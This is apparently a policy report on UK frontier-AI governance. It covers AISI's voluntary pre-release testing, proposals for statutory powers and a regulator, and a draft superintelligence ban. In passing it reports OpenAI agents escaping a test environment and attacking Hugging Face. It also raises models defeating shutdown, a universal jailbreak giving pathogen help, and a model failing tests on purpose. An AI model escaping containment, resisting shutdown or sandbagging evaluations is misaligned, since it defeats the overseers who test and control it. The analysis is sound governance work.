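Whether to wait is partly a matter of arithmetic. A delay gives the government time to learn, which makes it less likely to pass a bad law. It also leaves people exposed for longer to any harm that a law would have prevented. Let $b$ be the fall in the chance of a bad law, $C$ the cost of a bad law, $h$ the yearly chance of a preventable harm, $T$ the number of years of delay and $H$ the size of the harm. Waiting is better if

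$$b \times C > h \times T \times H.$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a bad law would cost the country £10bn, and that three years of study would cut the chance of passing one from 50% to 20%. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × £10bn, or £3bn. Suppose also that each year without a law carries a 2% chance of a £40bn disaster that the law would have prevented. The expected cost over three years is 0.02 × 3 × £40bn, or £2.4bn, so waiting comes out £0.6bn ahead.

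But officials probably learn most at the beginning, so it helps to calculate each year separately. The table splits the same 30-point improvement unevenly across the three years and adds a column for faster AI progress, with a 4% yearly chance of disaster.

| Year of waiting | Fall in chance of a bad law | Value of the better law | Expected harm at 2% a year | Expected harm at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
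| First | 15 points | £1.5bn | £0.8bn | £1.6bn |
| Second | 10 points | £1.0bn | £0.8bn | £1.6bn |
| Third | 5 points | £0.5bn | £0.8bn | £1.6bn |

If the chance stays at 2% a year, the government should wait two years and then legislate, because the expected harm in the third year exceeds the benefit of waiting. Waiting three years would still be better than not waiting at all, so an overall benefit doesn't show that the government waited the right length of time. At 4%, even the first year isn't worth it. If the chance starts at 2% and doubles each year, the expected harm is £0.8bn in the first year, £1.6bn in the second and £3.2bn in the third, and the government should legislate after one year.

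Faster progress also affects the other side of the sum, though the direction is less clear. A law written today may go out of date sooner, which makes waiting more attractive. But a law written in three years may go out of date just as quickly, and officials may spend those years only keeping up. In that case $b$ is small and delay gains little. Overall, I expect the harm columns in the table to grow faster than the value column.

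Only preventable harm counts towards $h$. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the big American developers are not legally based in Britain and do not train their models there, and that no British statute applies to the increasingly capable models that Chinese companies release openly. This amounts to a claim that $h$ is small, however dangerous AI may be. If a British law could prevent only a quarter of the disasters in the example, the yearly chance of a preventable disaster would fall from 2% to 0.5% and the expected preventable harm to £0.2bn a year, and all three years of waiting would be worthwhile. AISI's testing in the meantime also lowers $h$, to the extent that it leads companies to fix problems.

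Very large harms strengthen the case for legislating sooner. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report that AISI helped to write, included the possibility of existential harm if governments did not intervene. Narayan called that scenario low-probability but said he took it seriously because the impact would be so high. A £10tn catastrophe with a yearly chance of one in ten thousand has an expected cost of £1bn, more than that of the £40bn disaster at 2%. But $C$ would also be enormous if a clumsy statute drove companies away from AISI and made a catastrophe slightly more likely. For harms this large, the answer depends almost entirely on whether a law would raise or lower a tiny probability, and nobody can measure that well.

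### Passing a flexible law now

Instead of passing a detailed law today or waiting years for one, Parliament could pass a short act that sets out principles and powers, and let ministers update the details as they learn. Lord Holmes asked for something like this in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted a "principles-based, outcomes-focused" bill at once, to end what he called a wait-and-see approach.

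A law that ministers can correct quickly does less damage when it is wrong, so there is less to gain from waiting. If the cost of a bad law in the example fell from £10bn to £4bn, the first year of waiting would be worth only £0.6bn, against £0.8bn of expected harm, so the government should legislate immediately.

The government has also taken this approach to chatbots. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Online Safety Act already covered most of the risks from chatbots, but that there was a "theoretical possibility" of gaps. Ministers therefore sought permissive powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring more chatbots under the act later, before anyone had shown exactly where the gaps were. Narayan saw no need for similar powers in frontier testing, and told the same hearing he had seen no reason to think that changing AISI's institutional design would improve its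 access to models.

Defenders of waiting can reply that flexibility does not solve the partnership problem, because companies may become guarded as soon as an enforcer exists, however easily ministers can amend its rules. A loosely worded act would also leave companies unsure what ministers might require next year, and Parliament usually examines ministers' later regulations less closely than a bill. Ministers may also be slow to use their powers, so even a flexible law could become outdated.

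How convincing this argument is depends on what the law would contain. A power to block releases requires a standard for how dangerous a model must be before it is blocked, and AISI's tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so lack of knowledge is still a fair reason to hesitate over granting that power. Requiring companies to give AISI access takes much less knowledge. After three years of testing, the government has a good idea of what its testers need, and it could leave the technical details to regulations. The main remaining objection is that companies would share less under a legal duty than they do now. Narayan told MPs that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States was getting pre-deployment access through a statute, so neither he nor his critics had a foreign example to show whether a duty would improve or worsen access.

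## The case for legal powers and a separate regulator

Critics of the voluntary system think there is a case for a legal duty even without a foreign example. If developers can refuse access, AISI is most likely to lack access when a model is dangerous. And if AISI's findings are not binding, the developer alone decides what to do about the danger.

### Why critics want compulsion

A developer that expects a bad result has a reason to withhold its model, so AISI will tend to see the models whose developers worried about them least. Its record of access could look excellent until the release for which testing mattered most. Even a company acting in good faith may skip the outside test because it is racing a rival and has run out of time, which is also when it is most likely to rush its own testing.

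Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI highly effective but think its way of working, which depends on seeing models before release, is under threat. In 2024 a Commons committee found that AISI had failed to get access to some developers' models before release. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Because AISI had no statutory powers, naming a company was about the harshest penalty available.

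Competition makes it harder for developers to act on what AISI finds. Suppose two companies are about to launch similar models and AISI finds the same flaw in both. If only one delays its launch for a month to fix the flaw, it loses customers to the other. A rule that delays both launches removes this disadvantage, which is one reason a company might want regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers, including independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out that OpenAI had an interest in this, since rich companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

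Developers told MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers and Law, they apply different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them. One company might therefore sell a model that another would hold back. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie objects that company owners, rather than the people's representatives, decided who could use Anthropic's Mythos.

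Testers who depend on invitations may also be lenient with the companies that invite them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported in November 2026. AISI is publicly funded, but it too needs companies to invite it back. With a legal right of access, it could publish a harsh finding without risking its next test.

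### What three reports proposed in 2026

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in its May 2024 blog post *Safety first?* that AISI's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. Its report of 13 July 2026 went further and proposed a dedicated regulator. This body could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when someone identified a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The researchers praised AISI's technical capacity but said it was disconnected from regulatory action, so the state could identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

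Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September that the laws that could apply to AI focus on users rather than designers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. Ministers regard the focus on users as deliberate. Narayan defended it again in April when asked about requiring independent safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, in an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

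The human rights committee wants an AI bill with heavier duties for higher-risk systems, compulsory transparency, and bans on uses incompatible with human rights. Its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the regime would cover the whole AI supply chain. Many of the harms that worry the committee come from everyday software. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists biased decisions, breaches of privacy, and people never learning that AI played a part in a decision about them, as well as systems that escape human control. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

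*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, deals most directly with AISI. The committee, formerly the Business and Trade Committee, has 11 members from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

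The committee identified ten gaps. The table sets them beside its remedies, which come mainly from the Society for Computers and Law's summary.

| What Britain lacks | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
| Statutory powers of access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
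| Independent verification of safety claims | A regulator can require it |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers substantiate their claims, and material changes trigger a new assessment |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Companies must report incidents |
| Power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend a service |
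| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger protection at home and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility across the supply chain, with remedies for individuals |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The gap the committee identified on training and testing concerns what happens before a model is launched. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* recounts how OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data. A power to block releases would not have prevented this, because the damage happened during testing. A power to pause dangerous tests might have helped, if a British regulator could have used it against a company testing in America.

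The two parliamentary committees would give their regulators different jobs. Sobel's regulator would set policy itself, while the Commons committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, with AISI supplying evidence and the regulator enforcing the result. A good reason to let ministers set the limits is that voters can remove them, but ministers also want investment from the companies they would be limiting. Parliament could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring ministers to publish the limits before AISI tests a model, because the model's developer could much more easily influence a limit announced afterwards.

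A regulator for all AI would also overlap with existing bodies. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI, and that they warned the human rights committee that powers alone would not be enough. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed a single AI regulator in the June debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, preferring that existing regulators adopt common principles. His objection is much weaker against a body that covers only frontier models, since no existing regulator handles those well. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator of this kind.

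### AISI as regulator, or as adviser to one

The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI itself to be the regulator. Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI also drafted the private member's bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced. In a briefing written before DSIT was abolished, ControlAI proposed that AISI license frontier developers and enforce safety standards on companies whose models exceed certain levels of computing power and general intelligence. The Commons committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. The table below fills in some details left open in both proposals.

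| | Today | AISI as regulator | AISI beside a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Each developer | Parliament in outline, AISI in detail | Ministers, on AISI's evidence |
| Who tests | The developer, and AISI if invited | AISI, by right | AISI and other independent evaluators, by right |
| Who enforces | Nobody outside the company | AISI | The regulator |

Giving AISI enforcement powers would probably damage trust more than creating a separate regulator, because companies would be guarded with testers who could punish them. A separate regulator would not remove the problem, because AISI would still have to report serious dangers. One workable rule might be that AISI keeps flaws confidential if the developer fixes them before launch, but must tell the regulator about any unfixed danger above the legal limit.

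Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence, but it investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to access models without any power to punish their developers. The comparison is imperfect because accident investigators usually arrive after the harm, while AISI tries to act before it occurs.

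Recruitment also favours separation, though less clearly. Turning AISI into a regulator might drive away staff who joined to do research, but a new regulator would need technical staff too. If it hired only lawyers and caseworkers, it would have to accept AISI's conclusions largely unchecked, and AISI would in effect be the regulator. To hire enough scientists to question AISI's work, it would have to compete with AISI for the same people.

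A legal right of access would make AISI more independent of companies under either design, but not of ministers. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, close to a prime minister who also wants Britain to use more AI. If it could block launches while it was there, companies would lobby Downing Street, and the public would have trouble telling a safety decision from a political one. So making AISI the regulator would also mean moving it out of government departments.

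The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had earlier proposed making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but without enforcement powers. AISI would develop the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools, and support outside assessments of models and of developers' safety practices. The think tank opposed making AISI a regulator. Its plan would have protected AISI from ministers, but developers could still have ignored AISI's findings unless another body had the power to enforce them.

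### A dangerous model two weeks before release

In a hypothetical case, an American developer plans to launch a model in 14 days and has given AISI access. On the third day, the testers find that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen when its safeguards are off. They also find a universal jailbreak that gets the same help from the version the company plans to sell.

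AISI currently sends the developer a private report. The developer may delay the launch, patch its filters and invite AISI to try again, or decide that AISI has overstated the danger and launch on time. AISI can warn ministers and allied governments, and a minister can telephone the chief executive, but none of them can use AISI's findings to order a delay. Publishing a jailbreak would put pressure on the company but also help attackers.

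If AISI were the regulator, it could order the developer on the fourth day to wait. This would be faster because no other body would need to read the evidence first. But the people who ran the test, or their colleagues, would also decide whether the results justified stopping the launch. If the company appealed, AISI would have to defend both its science and its decision, and it might become reluctant to admit a mistake in either.

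AISI would pass its findings to a separate regulator, which would compare them with the limits ministers had set. The regulator would also hear the company's reply and might ask another evaluator to check the results. This could easily take more than the remaining ten days, so the regulator would need the power to hold the launch for a few weeks on AISI's evidence alone. Without that power, the company could launch on schedule before the regulator had reached a decision.

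A second check is worth the time because AISI will sometimes be wrong. A working jailbreak is hard to dispute, but whether it creates enough risk to cross a legal limit is a matter of judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 models exceed the limit, and that AISI flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 models that exceed the limit and 95 that don't, so about 70% of stop orders based on its flags alone would be mistakes.

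If a second evaluator were equally accurate and made errors independent of AISI's, the two would agree to stop 32 dangerous models and only 9 or 10 acceptable ones. But requiring both to agree would raise the number of dangerous models getting through from 10 to 18. This favours a short hold based on AISI's finding alone and a longer ban only after a second check, with a lower threshold when a mistake could kill many people. The benefit disappears if the second evaluator only rereads AISI's report, because it would then repeat AISI's errors.

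In all three versions, AISI had access to the model in time. Today, the developer could legally have withheld it until launch day, and nobody in government would have known about the pathogen. Under either design, withholding the model would break the law.

### What the European Union can already do

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself or through independent experts. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. That August, IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* described AISI's approach as lighter than that of its European counterparts.

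The European Commission both assesses models and enforces the rules, so the European system is closer to making AISI a regulator than to creating a separate one. But the Commission's powers apply mainly to models on the European market and do not include a general right to test every model before launch. In the imagined case, AISI might know about the danger earlier, while the Commission might have more power to act on it once the model was on sale.

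### Whether a British law would work

Developers might respond to a British law by withholding their products from Britain. They seem unlikely to withdraw completely if the law only requires access, because AISI's tests cost a developer little compared with losing all its British customers. Powers to block a launch would be more expensive for companies. Some of the largest have at least accepted binding rules in principle. OpenAI has called for mandatory requirements. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Neither proposal commits the company to obeying a British regulator, and both companies would presumably prefer rules they had helped write.

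If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a company would be more likely to delay its British launch than to cancel it. It could launch in America first and send the model to AISI afterwards. AISI would then test the model before its British release, but too late to give early warning of dangers in a model already available elsewhere. This seriously limits what a British access law can guarantee, however carefully it is drafted.

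The same limit applies to stopping a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. The clause ministers tabled in October would cover AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith, but a British inspector would still struggle to enter a data centre in Texas without American help. Blocking sales in Britain would not stop a hacker abroad from using the model against British targets, and would do very little about a model whose weights anyone can download. California is better placed because several of the biggest developers are based there. In November a panel convened by its governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

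British powers would work best on companies that want British customers, offices or public contracts, and would work better if other countries had similar rules. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee that they would welcome more harmonised standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. CEPA's article warns of the alternative, a patchwork in which each government runs its own tests to its own standards. The Commons committee wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek cooperation on access and safety assessments, but insists ministers should not delay domestic safeguards while they negotiate.

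Companies compelled to give access could also do only what the law requires. A statute can require a company to supply a version of its model without safeguards, a minimum number of days for testing and enough computing power to test it properly, but it cannot require the willing help that OpenAI's engineers gave in 2025. However, companies can be just as unhelpful under a voluntary agreement, and AISI then has no legal minimum to fall back on.

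Parliament could keep voluntary agreements for help beyond the legal minimum and offer a faster decision to companies that provide that extra help. The EU may provide the first good evidence on whether compulsion discourages more help than it secures, because the same developers now face compulsory powers there while working with AISI voluntarily.

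## The case that testing models is not enough, with or without legal powers

A regulator could give AISI's findings legal force, but those findings would still come mainly from tests of models. Some critics think this relies too heavily on testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing a model on its own reveals too little about the harm it will do once people use it. ControlAI argues that nobody should build the most powerful systems at all, and that measuring how dangerous they are will not prevent anyone from building them. Both groups also want statutory powers, but neither thinks a legal right to test models would be enough.

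### One model in two hospitals

In its 2024 post *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that an AI system's safety "is not an inherent property" that testers can measure in isolation. Regulators testing a drug or an aircraft engine know fairly well how people will use it, so they can weigh its benefits against its risks. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so testers can't easily say what it is supposed to achieve or how much harm would be acceptable in return.

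Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital uses a model to summarise referral letters, and the model leaves out something important in 20 of every 1,000. If the doctors check the summaries carefully and catch 90% of these omissions, 2 get through. In a busier hospital using the same model, the doctors trust the software and catch only 30%, so 14 get through, seven times as many. Testing the model could show how often it leaves out something important, but somebody would have to observe the doctors to learn how many omissions they miss.

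The post drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluation or on safety in other industries. They had found that existing methods worked better for some risks than others, and were particularly poor at assessing effects on minorities. Many evaluators thought current practice served companies better than the public, because companies focus on performance and failures that could damage their reputations. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, "Governing AI is about more than just evaluating AI."

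The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test products where people use them. It suggested studying tools that the government was piloting, such as AI Red Box, and their effects on the officials who used them. It also wanted regulators to be able to block unsafe products, such as voice-cloning systems that help fraudsters. It estimated that an effective safety regime usually costs more than £100m a year, well above AISI's current £66m, and suggested that industry might have to pay part of it.

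By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was proposing a dedicated regulator, but the government had not decided which risks any new rules should address. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling to agree.

### The Lords committee's complaint

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had made a related criticism in its February 2024 report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It thought the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety. It wanted the government to give more attention to economic opportunities and to nearer risks such as cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. The committee considered catastrophes less likely but did not rule them out.

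This complaint is mostly about which dangers AISI should look for, and AISI could address much of it by testing models for different things. It partly did so in 2025, when it changed its name and added a team on criminal misuse, but that did little for people worried about biased or unreliable software. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting crime and security threats.

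Near risks have also become harder to separate from distant ones. In 2024, AI agents escaping their developers' control sounded like a distant risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was nowhere near a threat to human existence, but it was both a loss of control and a cyberattack, which the committee had listed among the nearer risks.

### Dangers that do not depend on the product

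The argument about context is weakest for weapons and hacking. A working recipe for anthrax is dangerous whether it comes from a chatbot or a hospital's software. A financial regulator could study how every British bank uses Mythos Preview and still not learn what a criminal could do with it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can build a new product around it, and regulators will not see most of those products.

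Context still affects how much harm such a model does, since some companies defend their networks much better than others. But a government that wants a warning before release can measure the model's abilities, while it can only guess where and how people will use them. Testing the model also saves work, because if 1,000 companies build on it, testers can find a flaw in it once instead of 1,000 times.

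Aviation authorities certify aircraft engines, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's examples, on their own and then certify the aircraft that use them. Britain could sensibly compromise in the same way, by continuing to test models and adding tests in hospitals, schools and offices. DSIT wrote in AISI's founding paper that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", meaning knowledge of the technology and of how it and people affect each other. Paying for both kinds of testing would be difficult. People who are good at breaking a chatbot's safeguards may know very little about hospital wards, and if AISI did both on its present budget it would do less of each.

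### Why ControlAI wants a ban

ControlAI's supporters accept that some dangers are in the model itself, and think these could become too great to manage. If AISI tested a new system and found that it could defeat any attempt to shut it down, the system would already exist, and the warning might come too late for anyone to act on it. Testing such a system might itself be dangerous.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who took up ControlAI's proposal, called for regulation in December 2025 in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. By the following summer, he was describing the danger as an "early warning shot" and saying there might not be many more. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat of extinction, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament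 (2026). In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister pointed to AISI's work and said its findings were helping to strengthen safeguards.

AISI has since given supporters of a ban some of their best evidence. In a letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026, it wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quoted AISI as being "highly uncertain" about where AI was heading. Supporters of a ban think this uncertainty is a reason to stop. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham instead wants an international agreement under which humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.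 Development would continue under those conditions.

### What the bill would prohibit

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* gives the fullest account of how the ban would work, but this draft predates the bill's introduction, so Parliament's version may differ in places.

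The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, get around or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that two American bills instead cover AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The British definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, but it might cover software that few people would call superintelligent, such as a fairly narrow hacking tool that could disable police communications.

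It would be a crime to develop such a system deliberately or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one deliberately. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay up to £18m or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the model. The draft also controls what it calls precursors, things that could bring superintelligence closer.

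| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, and anything else ministers specify | Designated suppliers record who uses it and how much, and all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
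| Accelerants | AI systems that do substantial AI research without people approving each main stage | A complete ban, with the same penalties as for superintelligence |

The precursor rules would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligent system. Under the draft, work designed to make a model materially better at hacking on its own counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Security companies want models with this skill to find weaknesses before criminals do, but good intentions are no defence under the draft. It also binds the Crown, which includes government departments, and has no general exemption for safety research. When AISI gives a model better tools to find the upper limit of its hacking ability, a lawyer could argue that the institute is improving a forbidden skill, though Parliament could fix this with an exemption.

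A larger problem is that the draft does not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom. It would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but not a company that does all its research and training in America. The government made a similar point about peers' separate proposal for an emergency "kill switch". It said blocking access in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere, according to Mondaq. ControlAI wants to address this with a treaty, and its draft would oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year. But a treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, and a British law could not make them sign.

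### The second reading

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. But the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

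The bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November, but MPs almost certainly never debated it. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it 12th of 28 backbenchers' bills for that day, and the Commons takes such bills in order until 2.30pm. After that, a single objection stops a bill from progressing, and the government already opposed this one. ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reported that even the first bill on the list, on housing and second homes, stalled. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would have been wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before.

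### A ban would need testers too

ControlAI's draft would give inspectors more power over models than AISI has ever had. Inspectors could require a company to let them test any AI system unobserved, and could forbid the company to keep a record of the tests. The home secretary could delegate this work to another public body, and AISI would be an obvious choice. A ban would therefore make expert testers more important.

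It would also require more certainty from them. The draft's rules on precautions treat an improvement in a dangerous skill as "material" if an expert evaluator would consider it meaningful. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, so a result like that would be poor evidence in a criminal trial. Showing that a model is below a limit is even harder. Testers would need to see it fail about 370 times in a row to be reasonably confident that its true success rate was below 1%, and even then it might have failed on purpose.

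Supporters of a ban can reply that the law should stop companies well before the dangerous point, so nobody has to find that point exactly. Some of the draft's rules don't depend on test scores. Inspectors could check records of who is using large amounts of computing power, or ask whether humans approved each stage of a research project. The American House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new department had set safety rules. Such limits are easier to enforce but less precise. They would stop some harmless work, and they could miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when someone gives it more computing power for each task.

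### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test the argument about context by comparing the failures of 50 products built on one model with AISI's results for that model. If the results predicted most of the failures, there would be less need to test each product separately. If the failures varied widely between products, as in the two hospitals, the case for sector regulators would be much stronger. But no study could show how much to spend on preventing a small chance of mass death and how much on preventing frequent, smaller injustices such as biased hiring. Counting expected deaths would not settle this, because it would leave out most of the harm from biased hiring.

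Evidence could also settle parts of the argument about a ban. It could show whether dangerous skills appear gradually enough for testers to give a warning, whether safety techniques keep working as models improve, and whether inspectors could catch a country that broke a treaty. Directly testing whether people could control a superintelligent system would mean building one, which would not be safe, so people have to decide what to do without that evidence. ControlAI's draft would prohibit such systems and has no procedure for approving one that somebody claims is safe, while the government would let development continue with checks. Two people could agree that superintelligence carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about a ban. One might think that no company has the right to impose that risk on everyone else, and the other that too many people would die without the medical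 advances it might bring.

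## Whether companies give access when they are free to refuse

AISI can only ask to see a model before release, whereas inspectors under ControlAI's draft could demand to test a company's AI systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all agreed to an AISI request at least once, but they have also released models that AISI reportedly could not test first.

### The dispute of 2024

A week after the Bletchley summit, a minister told Parliament that the government had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called it a game changer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* listed the companies involved as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It said the arrangements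 "envisage" government tests before and after deployment, which is weaker than a promise to give AISI every new model. The Ada Lovelace Institute later described a firmer commitment by only four companies, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, to give AISI pre-release access to their latest models. These differing accounts made it hard to say when a company had broken a commitment.

By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, The Verge Today's summary of a Financial Times report, adds that the institute already had access to unreleased models such as Google's Gemini Ultra.

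In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI requested. It relied on "recent reporting", so this is probably not independent confirmation.

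That month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) cited Politico's reports that companies had refused access and said they would be a major concern "if accurate". The committee asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, what the developers had changed, and whether any developer had declined to make a change. The technology secretary had already declined to tell the Commons which models AISI would test. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that DSIT had not said by the time of publication whether AISI had tested all the models companies had agreed to provide, though the magazine had asked.

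### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deployment"

Google looked like the most cooperative developer in 2024, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 before AISI had seen it. Fortune (2025) asked the company in April whether AISI had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer the question in its statement.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Companies there had promised to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google replied that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This was true but left out that Google, as it told TIME, had shared the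 model with AISI only after the March release.

Google's head of product for Gemini had defended the missing safety report by calling the March version "experimental" and saying a full report would follow at the production launch. But the company had already offered that version to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. AISI's test came too late to be "pre-deployment" by that definition, though a test in April could still count if deployment means the production launch.

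That year, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". A developer bound only by its own promises can usually decide which releases they cover.

### The record by developer

AISI had better access in the first half of 2026. In April it received Mythos Preview (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In June a minister told the Lords that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). One peer described Fable 5 as essentially Mythos 5 with guardrails.

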